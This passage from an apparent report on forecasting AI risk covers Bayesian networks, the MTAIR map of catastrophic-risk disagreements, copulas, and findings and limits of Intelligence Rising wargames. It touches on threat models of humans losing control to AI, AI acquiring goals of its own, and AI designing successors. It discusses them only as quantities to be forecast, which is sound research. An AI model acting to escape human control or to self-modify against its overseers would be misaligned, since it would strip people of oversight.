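The network needs nine estimates, including the one for speed, instead of the 15 needed if everything could depend on everything else. Humans keep control and share power widely in 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 25 percent of futures. People can also revise the arrangements in three quarters of these, or 18.75 percent of all futures. The overall chances of control, sharing and revision are 80, 30 and 42.5 percent, so multiplying them as if they were independent would put the chance of all three at only 10.2 percent.

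Evidence also works backwards through the network. A forecaster who learned that humans had lost control would raise the probability of fast progress from 50 to 75 percent, because loss of control is three times as likely when progress is fast. That increase would lower the chance of widely shared power from 30 to 25 percent, although no arrow connects control and sharing.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes what is probably the largest attempt to draw such connections for advanced AI. The project maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers different routes to human-level machine intelligence, how suddenly abilities might improve, whether trained systems acquire goals of their own, how much safety research helps, and how disasters might unfold. In one chain, whether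 advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how quickly its abilities could grow, and so the chance of catastrophe.

An arrow in the MTAIR map means only that learning about one question should change the estimate for another. One need not cause the other, so the map doesn't automatically show what a policy would achieve. The software accepts probabilities, including a user's own, but the 2022 report describes this as an initial implementation. The project's main product was the map, which its members built by hand from published arguments and conversations with experts.

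Researchers have since turned to narrower problems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents cyberattack scenarios as a Bayesian network and draws random samples from it to estimate the harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using such networks to decide when a risk has become unacceptable, but leaves open whether one large network or several smaller ones would work better. The method suits cyberattacks because there are records of earlier attacks, but there are no such records for disempowerment by AI.

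The number of estimates a network needs grows quickly as each variable depends on more others. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs 8 estimates, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so an ordinary network can't represent economic and political power strengthening each other. Modellers can get around this by giving each variable a separate node for each year, so that wealth in 2030 affects politics in 2031, which affects wealth in 2032. But the number of estimates then grows with every year added.

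*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists another tool, the *copula*, a formula that describes how variables move together, separately from how each one behaves alone. It suits quantities such as the number of attacks and the damage per attack, but someone still has to specify how strong the connection is.

Jackson and colleagues warn that these added estimates may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the dependence. They recommend keeping models small and comparing several with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If all the models rank the same safety measure first, a planner can act on the ranking even if the models disagree about the size of the risk. But leaving dependence out amounts to estimating its strength as exactly zero. In the opening example, someone who knows only that the good state gives each dimension between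 a 60 and a 90 percent chance, and that the bad state reverses those odds, can still place the answer between 14 and 36.5 percent. Assuming independence gives 12.5 percent, which is below that range.

### Playing out the combinations

Games let people explore feedback and the order of events without specifying every connection beforehand. In Intelligence Rising, players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research effort, without knowing what the others chose. A facilitator then works out what happens. Teams also have a budget and levels of "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, so success in one area can make actions possible in another.

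Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and looked for patterns in them. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so no single winner emerged. Companies tended to tell governments that they took safety seriously but gave it less priority internally. Races usually split the players into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A model that forecast the technical race and the risk of war separately would miss this link, because a bloc nearing victory in the race raises the risk of war.

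The games are weak evidence about how likely any of this is. The three facilitators who reported the patterns also helped design the game and decided what happened in it, so a pattern might reflect their expectations. They shared lessons with each other along the way and completed a standard record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. The technology tree fixes the steps of AI progress in advance, so the games can't test whether that progress will happen.

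More games of the same kind would not solve these problems. Three yes-or-no dimensions have eight combinations, so 43 games provide about five examples of each on average, and the players' choices are not random samples of what real governments would do. Forecasters can use the games to find connections they had overlooked, then estimate their strength in some other way.
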